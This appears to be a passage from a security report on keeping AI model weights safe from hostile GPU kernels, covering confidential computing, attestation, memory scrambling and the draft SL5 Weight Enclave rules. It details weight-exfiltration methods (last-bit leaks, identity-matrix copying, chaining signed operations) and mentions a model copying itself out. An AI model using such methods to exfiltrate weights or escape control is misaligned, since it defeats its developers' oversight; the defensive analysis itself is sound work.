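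An operator could limit the damage by giving the kernel access to one layer at a time, with separate bounds for reading and writing. Guardian does not offer this, since it has a single partition per program. Even with these limits, a kernel that speeds up every layer would have access to the whole model over a single pass.

Functional equivalence is the only property in the table that rules out this copy, because the reference program would not output a row of weights. However, SentryWard's proof covers one set of tensor sizes at a time, so a kernel could behave correctly at the sizes the operator checked and copy weights at others. The operator would have to launch only the configurations that passed.

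SentryWard also treats numbers as exact, but a GPU rounds them. In exact arithmetic, (x + w) − w always equals x. Suppose instead that a computer keeps only three significant digits and x is 1.23. If w is 4.56, the sum is 5.79 and the result is 1.23. If w is 456, the sum rounds to 457 and the result is 1. A kernel could use such differences to reveal something about a weight w while remaining equivalent to the reference in exact arithmetic.

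Ordinary tests have to tolerate rounding, so a kernel could use a simpler method and hide the weights in the last bit of each number it outputs. Changing that bit in a bf16 number alters it by less than 1%. A layer that produces 4,096 numbers per token could leak 512 bytes per token this way. Leaking the 30 GB model would take about 59 million tokens, or some 16 hours at 1,000 tokens a second. The thief would also need access to the layer's output, which researchers often save to compare a new kernel with the standard one.

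Even a perfectly honest kernel can reveal the weights to someone who chooses its input and sees its output. A matrix kernel multiplies an input X by the weights W. If X is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, then

X × W = W.

The correct output is an exact copy of the layer's weights. Copying a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights takes one launch with an input of the same size. To prevent this, the operator has to control the kernel's inputs and who can read its output.

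## Hardware enclaves and signed-code rules for systems that hold weights

An operator who controls a kernel's inputs and output must still trust the rest of the machine. On a rented server, the cloud provider's administrators and host software can normally bypass the operator's program and read GPU memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to block this access. It does not restrict a hostile kernel that the operator's own program launches, so some security designs also restrict which code may run on systems that hold the weights.

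### How weights reach a confidential GPU

NVIDIA has offered confidential computing on its GPUs since the Hopper generation, but it keeps much of the design secret. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University pieced together how the system works on the H100 from driver code, patents and experiments.

The GPU relies on a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the host software can't read it. Suppose a program in that machine loads one layer of the example 30 GB model:

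1. The program decrypts the layer's file inside the virtual machine's private memory.
2. NVIDIA's software encrypts the layer again with a key it shares with the GPU. It puts the result in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read.
3. The GPU's copy engine fetches the encrypted layer over PCIe, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it.
4. The copy engine writes the layer to the compute protected region, the part of device memory set aside for confidential work.
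5. The model's kernels read the layer from there with ordinary loads.

The encryption method is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, according to an article in ACM Queue. Gu, Valdez and colleagues found 44 separate keys for traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, 32 of them for the copy engines.

The protection depends on where the weights are:

| Location | Form of the weights | What keeps the host out |
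|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine's private memory | Encrypted in DRAM | A key held by the CPU |
| Staging buffer and PCIe connection | Encrypted | A key shared by NVIDIA's software and the GPU |
| Protected region of device memory | Unencrypted | A hardware firewall |

Device memory is the weakest of the three against a physical attack. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that the GPU controls who may read the weights there but stores them unencrypted. Encrypting them would slow every pass through the model. NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package to probe the memory, an attack that Gu, Valdez and colleagues describe as difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

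Confidential mode also makes it clearer when the GPU erases old data. A dedicated security processor can wipe pages when a program frees them. On a reset, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes its memory before the host can access it again.

The IBM and Ohio State researchers could use only one GPU per confidential virtual machine on their H100 server. According to NVIDIA, its newer HGX B200 and B300 systems extend the protection to up to eight GPUs and encrypt the NVLink traffic between them. A one-terabyte model would fit if each of the eight GPUs had at least 125 GB available for weights.

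### What attestation proves

Before sending weights to a rented GPU, the operator needs evidence that the GPU is genuine and has its protections on. Attestation provides this. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret key into each GPU. The GPU derives a second key from that key and measurements of its firmware, then signs a report with the second key.

The report contains 64 records, each with a cryptographic hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Software in the virtual machine first checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA's root certificate and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them. It then compares the hashes with NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware, and the check fails if any hash differs.

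A successful check establishes that the GPU is a real NVIDIA device in a known state. It doesn't cover a research kernel that the program loads later, because the kernel is neither firmware nor configuration. The CPU's separate attestation of the virtual machine has a similar limit. If researchers can install packages after the machine starts, evidence about how it started won't show what they installed.

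### Research kernels inside the boundary

A research kernel reaches the GPU in much the same way as the weights. The copy engine decrypts it into the protected region, and the GPU runs it. Encryption stops the host from changing the kernel in transit, but no step checks which addresses the kernel will read. The GPU refuses firmware without a valid NVIDIA signature, but ordinary CUDA kernels don't need one.

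Once the kernel is running in the model's context, it shares the model's page table and can presumably read the weights just as it could without confidential mode. Gu, Valdez and colleagues didn't test this, so it is an inference from the design. They warn that attacks such as Guo and colleagues' code injection become "particularly critical" if an attacker gets into the confidential virtual machine, and a researcher with an account on that machine already has that access.

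The GPU limits where a custom kernel can write. After a compute engine has used the protected region, the GPU blocks it from all other memory, and any attempt to access that memory causes a fault. A kernel therefore can't write the weights to a buffer that the host can read. However, CPU code in the virtual machine can copy the kernel's output back through the encrypted channel, receive it unencrypted, and could then send it over the network. The limit is useful only if the operator also controls the CPU code.

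Confidential computing does help when the untrusted person is outside the virtual machine. A researcher with root access to the host, for example, could normally load a modified driver and map the model's memory. In confidential mode, the GPU driver runs inside the virtual machine, and the firewall blocks the host.

### What outsiders could check

Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the GPU's control registers from the host, four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02% (1,042 reads) with it on. NVIDIA doesn't document most of these registers, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the ones still readable matter, and they asked NVIDIA why it leaves them open.

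They had more success with the messages the driver sends to the GPU's management processor. The contents were encrypted, but the information about the message queue was not, so a hostile host could follow when the driver issued commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some of them. Larger memory transfers on the same route also took noticeably longer, which could reveal their size.

None of these findings gave the host a copy of the weights. The researchers conclude in their conference slides that the system protects bulk data but "not always the context around it". The biggest gap in their review is the CUDA runtime, which ordinary programs use to copy weights and launch kernels. NVIDIA hasn't published the runtime's code, and the researchers marked the secrecy and integrity of that route as unknown.

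### The price in speed

NVIDIA says a model in confidential mode runs at up to 98% of its normal speed. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) report a larger slowdown when serving language models on two Blackwell systems. Throughput fell by 13% to 27%, and restoring saved intermediate results from earlier text could take more than twice as long. The preprint comes from Phala, which sells confidential computing and so has little reason to exaggerate the slowdown.

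Both claims can be right. Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication on a B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delay came from moving data between the virtual machine and the GPU, so it depends on how much data a program moves. "Up to 98%" is also a best case. To make up for a loss of 13% to 27%, an operator would need about 15% to 37% more GPUs.

The slowdown mainly affects the service as a whole, and a kernel developer would hardly notice it when timing a kernel on data already in device memory.

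### Graviton and Ascend-CC

NVIDIA's security boundary surrounds the whole confidential virtual machine and its GPU. Graviton, a 2018 research design by Volos and colleagues, put a smaller boundary around each GPU context. It changed the GPU's command processor, which receives instructions from the driver, to track which context owned each page of protected memory. The command processor then blocked any attempt by the driver to map one context's page into another.

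Graviton would let an operator put the weights in one context and a research kernel in another without having to trust the driver. A driver bug of the kind NVIDIA keeps fixing, or the modified driver that Zhu and colleagues built, should then be unable to map the model's pages for the researcher. Graviton would be less useful against Rowhammer, because a flipped bit changes a page table without a request to the command processor. It also does not stop a kernel in the same context as the weights from reading them.

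Nobody outside NVIDIA could build Graviton into a real NVIDIA GPU, so its designers had to evaluate it by emulation, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues note.

Ascend-CC, a 2024 design for Huawei's AI processors, doesn't trust the host CPU at all, not even a confidential virtual machine running on it. The AI processor controls when the host can access its memory. Its firmware also attests to the sequence of tasks the processor runs, so a model's owner can check that the host hasn't added, removed or reordered any.

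Graviton limits what memory a kernel can reach, while Ascend-CC controls the order in which approved kernels run. A system that holds weights could use both. Each kernel in an attested sequence can still read everything in its context, and someone has to judge whether the approved kernels are safe.

### CloakLM's scrambled memory

Jain and colleagues take a cheaper approach that needs no new hardware. They assume that an attacker gets a raw copy of device memory or PCIe traffic, and try to make that copy useless. AI frameworks usually store a model's layers in order, in long unbroken stretches of memory, which makes the copy easy to interpret.

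CloakLM breaks up this pattern by loading the layers in random order, moving their 2 MB pages to random physical locations, and filling idle PCIe capacity with meaningless traffic. The page table records where each page went, so the model's own kernels can still read each layer intact at ordinary virtual addresses.

The researchers tested it on L40S cards with Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 30 billion weights:

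| Measurement | Normal | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model rebuilt from a memory copy in about eight hours | 11 GB | No more than 64 MB |
| Accuracy of a small classifier rebuilt from PCIe traffic | About 90% | About 50% |
| Time to copy 48 GB over PCIe | 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |
| Extra time to load a model with 30 billion weights | None | 35.5 seconds |
| Time to shuffle the pages on one GPU | None | About 1.5 seconds |
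| Extra delay per step of text generation | None | Too small to measure |

The classifier chose between two answers, so 50% is no better than guessing. The test simulated the PCIe attack because the researchers lacked the hardware to intercept real traffic. Reshuffling the pages while the model runs gives more protection against an observer who watches for a long time, and performance stayed stable when CloakLM reshuffled them once every 1,500 steps.

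This overhead is low, but the method gives little protection against a research kernel. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can change the kernels that run the model or read the page mappings, saying such attackers "can defeat any software-only layout defense". A kernel in the model's process doesn't need to defeat the scrambling, because it uses virtual addresses and the GPU undoes the scrambling whenever it translates one.

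CloakLM's account of one attack it sets out to stop also needs a correction. Jain and colleagues credit a paper they call "TunnelS" with showing that an outside host can copy a GPU's memory over idle PCIe capacity. The paper they cite is Zhang and colleagues' study of MIG, whose main attack is the covert channel between instances. Zhang and colleagues don't claim an attack over PCIe in their abstract or list of contributions.

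Zhang and colleagues copied device memory over PCIe to study the GPU's page tables. They did this by adding a function to NVIDIA's driver on the machine that held the GPU. An attacker who could make that change would already control the driver, which CloakLM's threat model assumes is trustworthy.

Zhang and colleagues could find and extract the page table of every running context from a copy of the GPU's memory, so someone with a complete copy of a CloakLM system's memory could presumably do the same and put the scrambled pages back in order. Jain and colleagues didn't test this attack. Their test attacker grouped neighbouring pages and tried different orders until the model gave a known correct answer.

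### Weight Enclaves in the SL5 Standard

Confidential computing and CloakLM both assume that the code running the model can be trusted. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats that code as a possible threat. The preliminary draft, version 0.1, describes what a developer would need to reach the highest of RAND's security levels by 2028 or 2029. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that worked with security staff from AI companies.

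The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. It puts model development on a network with no outside connections. Weight Enclaves are isolated systems inside that network for work that needs direct access to the most sensitive models, such as training, serving and fine-tuning.

Three of its rules bear directly on research kernels:

- Only authorised code may run in a Weight Enclave, and that code must pass testing and carry a valid signature first.
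- Interactive coding environments are banned there, so a researcher can't open a Python session beside the weights and try out a kernel.
- Experiments that AI models write and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined machines with few privileges.

The signature rule covers both the firmware of the GPU or other AI processor and the small programs that run on it. Thiergart and colleagues want the processor itself to check them, since a check by the host is worthless if an attacker controls the host. They say that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs don't meet this requirement because they depend on the confidential virtual machine for memory isolation and code verification.

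Checking code when it is loaded might also miss code that arrives as data, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments. If an enclave's GPUs could still run such code, the enclave would need to stop signed kernels from jumping to it.

The draft adds a second line of defence in case a bad kernel gets through. Hardware limits how much data can leave a Weight Enclave, so that copying a model takes too long to be practical. Thiergart and colleagues don't set the limit, but a simple calculation shows how it depends on the model. To make a theft take ten years, or about 316 million seconds, the limits would be

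Transferring a 30 GB model over ten years (about 3.16 × 10⁸ seconds) would require an average rate of about 95 bytes per second, and a 1 TB model would require about 3,200 bytes per second.

At roughly four bytes of text per token, the smaller model could send out only about 24 tokens a second across all its users, and the larger one about 800. According to the draft, the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Its proposed ways to save capacity are to remove a model's reasoning text or combine results before they cross the boundary.

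This limit would also slow subtler leaks. A kernel could hide weights in the last bit of each number it produced, but those numbers would still have to leave the enclave, and they would share an output limit of a few thousand bytes a second with the model's answers.

### Attacks that combine approved operations

Checking each operation separately doesn't rule out a composition attack, in which an attacker combines approved operations to leak data. Suppose a Weight Enclave has three signed operations. One multiplies an input by a layer's weights, one copies a result to an output buffer, and one sends that buffer to the CPU. In normal use, the program runs the multiplication for every layer and sends only the final result to the CPU.

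An attacker who has taken over the host could use the same operations differently:

1. Give the first layer the identity matrix as its input.
2. Run the signed multiplication, whose correct result is an exact copy of the layer's weights.
3. Run the signed copy to put that result in the output buffer.
4. Run the signed transfer to send the buffer to the CPU.

Every signature is valid, every operation works correctly, and the attacker needs no new kernel. Thiergart and colleagues say that current confidential-computing systems have no mechanism to prevent this attack, and they suggest two possible solutions.

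One option is to check the sequence of tasks, as Ascend-CC does. The processor's firmware would allow the copy and the transfer only after all the model's layers had run, so it would stop the attack at step 3. The firmware would have to check the operations' arguments as well as their order, because otherwise the host could run every layer as usual and then point the copy at the first layer's weights. Each new kernel would also change the approved sequence, and a model that uses different kernels for long and short prompts would need several approved sequences.

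The other answer is to allow only verified fused kernels. A fused kernel does the work of several smaller ones in a single launch. If one kernel took in a prompt and returned only the next token, the host would have no separate multiplication where it could insert the identity matrix. According to Thiergart and colleagues, a developer could do this without help from a chip maker, though the software might become more complex.

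The hard part is verifying that a kernel doesn't leak data, either by itself or in combination with the others. Not leaking data is a stronger property than staying within bounds. The verifier SentryWard checks that a kernel's results are correct but doesn't track where secret data goes. It failed to verify many ordinary kernels, and larger fused kernels would probably be harder to verify.

A fused kernel also has to let some information out to be useful. If researchers can request the output of any layer, which they often need to compare two kernels, the host regains much of the freedom that fusing removed.

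### What a signature establishes

To sign a kernel, a developer computes a cryptographic hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key. The system that runs the kernel checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one bit of the file has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the key approved this exact file, but not that the file is harmless. If a reviewer missed the extra lines in the hostile vLLM kernel described earlier and signed it, the kernel would pass the check and the GPU would run it.

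A signature on a Triton kernel's Python source doesn't cover the machine code that the compiler later generates from it, so the compiled kernel needs to be signed. A Triton kernel often has many compiled versions for different sizes and settings, and each needs its own signature. A Weight Enclave would have to receive these versions already compiled, since a compiler inside it would produce new, unsigned code.

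With Hugging Face's trusted publishers for downloadable kernels, the user similarly relies on who released the kernel. This helps against a stranger who uploads a malicious package under a familiar name, but not against a publisher's mistake or an intruder who takes over the publisher's account.

Signatures are still useful because they prevent a researcher from swapping in a different kernel after review and record who approved what. The draft also requires two people to approve critical operations on protected models, and each organisation defines which operations are critical. If a developer included kernel signing, a single dishonest reviewer couldn't approve a kernel alone.

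### New kernels every day

A researcher who tunes a kernel may compile dozens of versions in a day. Suppose a company has 20 such researchers, each of whom tries 20 versions daily, and a careful review takes half an hour. Reviewing every version would take

20 × 20 × 0.5 = 200 hours a day,

or the full working time of 25 reviewers. If each researcher submitted only the best version, it would take 10 hours.

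The draft allows quick experiments outside the Weight Enclaves, which makes the less burdensome arrangement possible. A researcher could tune a kernel on random matrices or a less sensitive model, then submit the finished version for testing and signing. Automatic checks could reduce the reviewers' work. KernelArmor's checks take 12 minutes, which would be acceptable for a finished kernel but tedious after every small change.

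Tuning a kernel outside the enclave works well for improving speed but less well for finding faults that depend on the actual weights. A kernel that uses low-precision numbers might work on random data and then fail in the enclave because one layer contains a few unusually large values. The researcher couldn't open a session in the enclave to look for the cause, and even adding a line to print the largest value would require another signature. Developers could reduce these delays by building common diagnostic options into the signed software.

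Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, would probably suffer more. Researchers often choose each measurement based on the last result, but the draft places their work inside the Weight Enclaves, where it bans interactive coding. They could use a signed tool with a fixed set of measurements, but making the tool more flexible would give an attacker more operations to combine.

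AI systems that write kernels raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. The draft was written with automated AI research in mind and lets a protected model send an experiment plan out of its enclave for less capable models to carry out. Kernels written by those models can't read the protected weights from outside the enclave. But if one of those kernels would make the protected model faster, it has to be tested and signed like a kernel written by a person. An AI system could produce candidates much faster than people could review them. Thiergart and colleagues also count a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, although this version of the draft has no measures specific to that threat.

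Developers don't have to accept these drawbacks yet. The Task Force wants them to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, and the draft focuses on preparations that take years. This is a reasonable answer to companies worried about falling behind, provided they practise the signing process before they need it. A team that had always tested kernels directly on its best model would struggle to change its habits in six months.

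In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues list the bandwidth limit as an open question, along with whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also don't know whether task-sequence checks or fused kernels are feasible for training, serving, fine-tuning and interpretability work, or whether processors with the required security features will be available in time. They urge AI developers to ask for these features while the chips are still being designed, because chip makers need years to add them.
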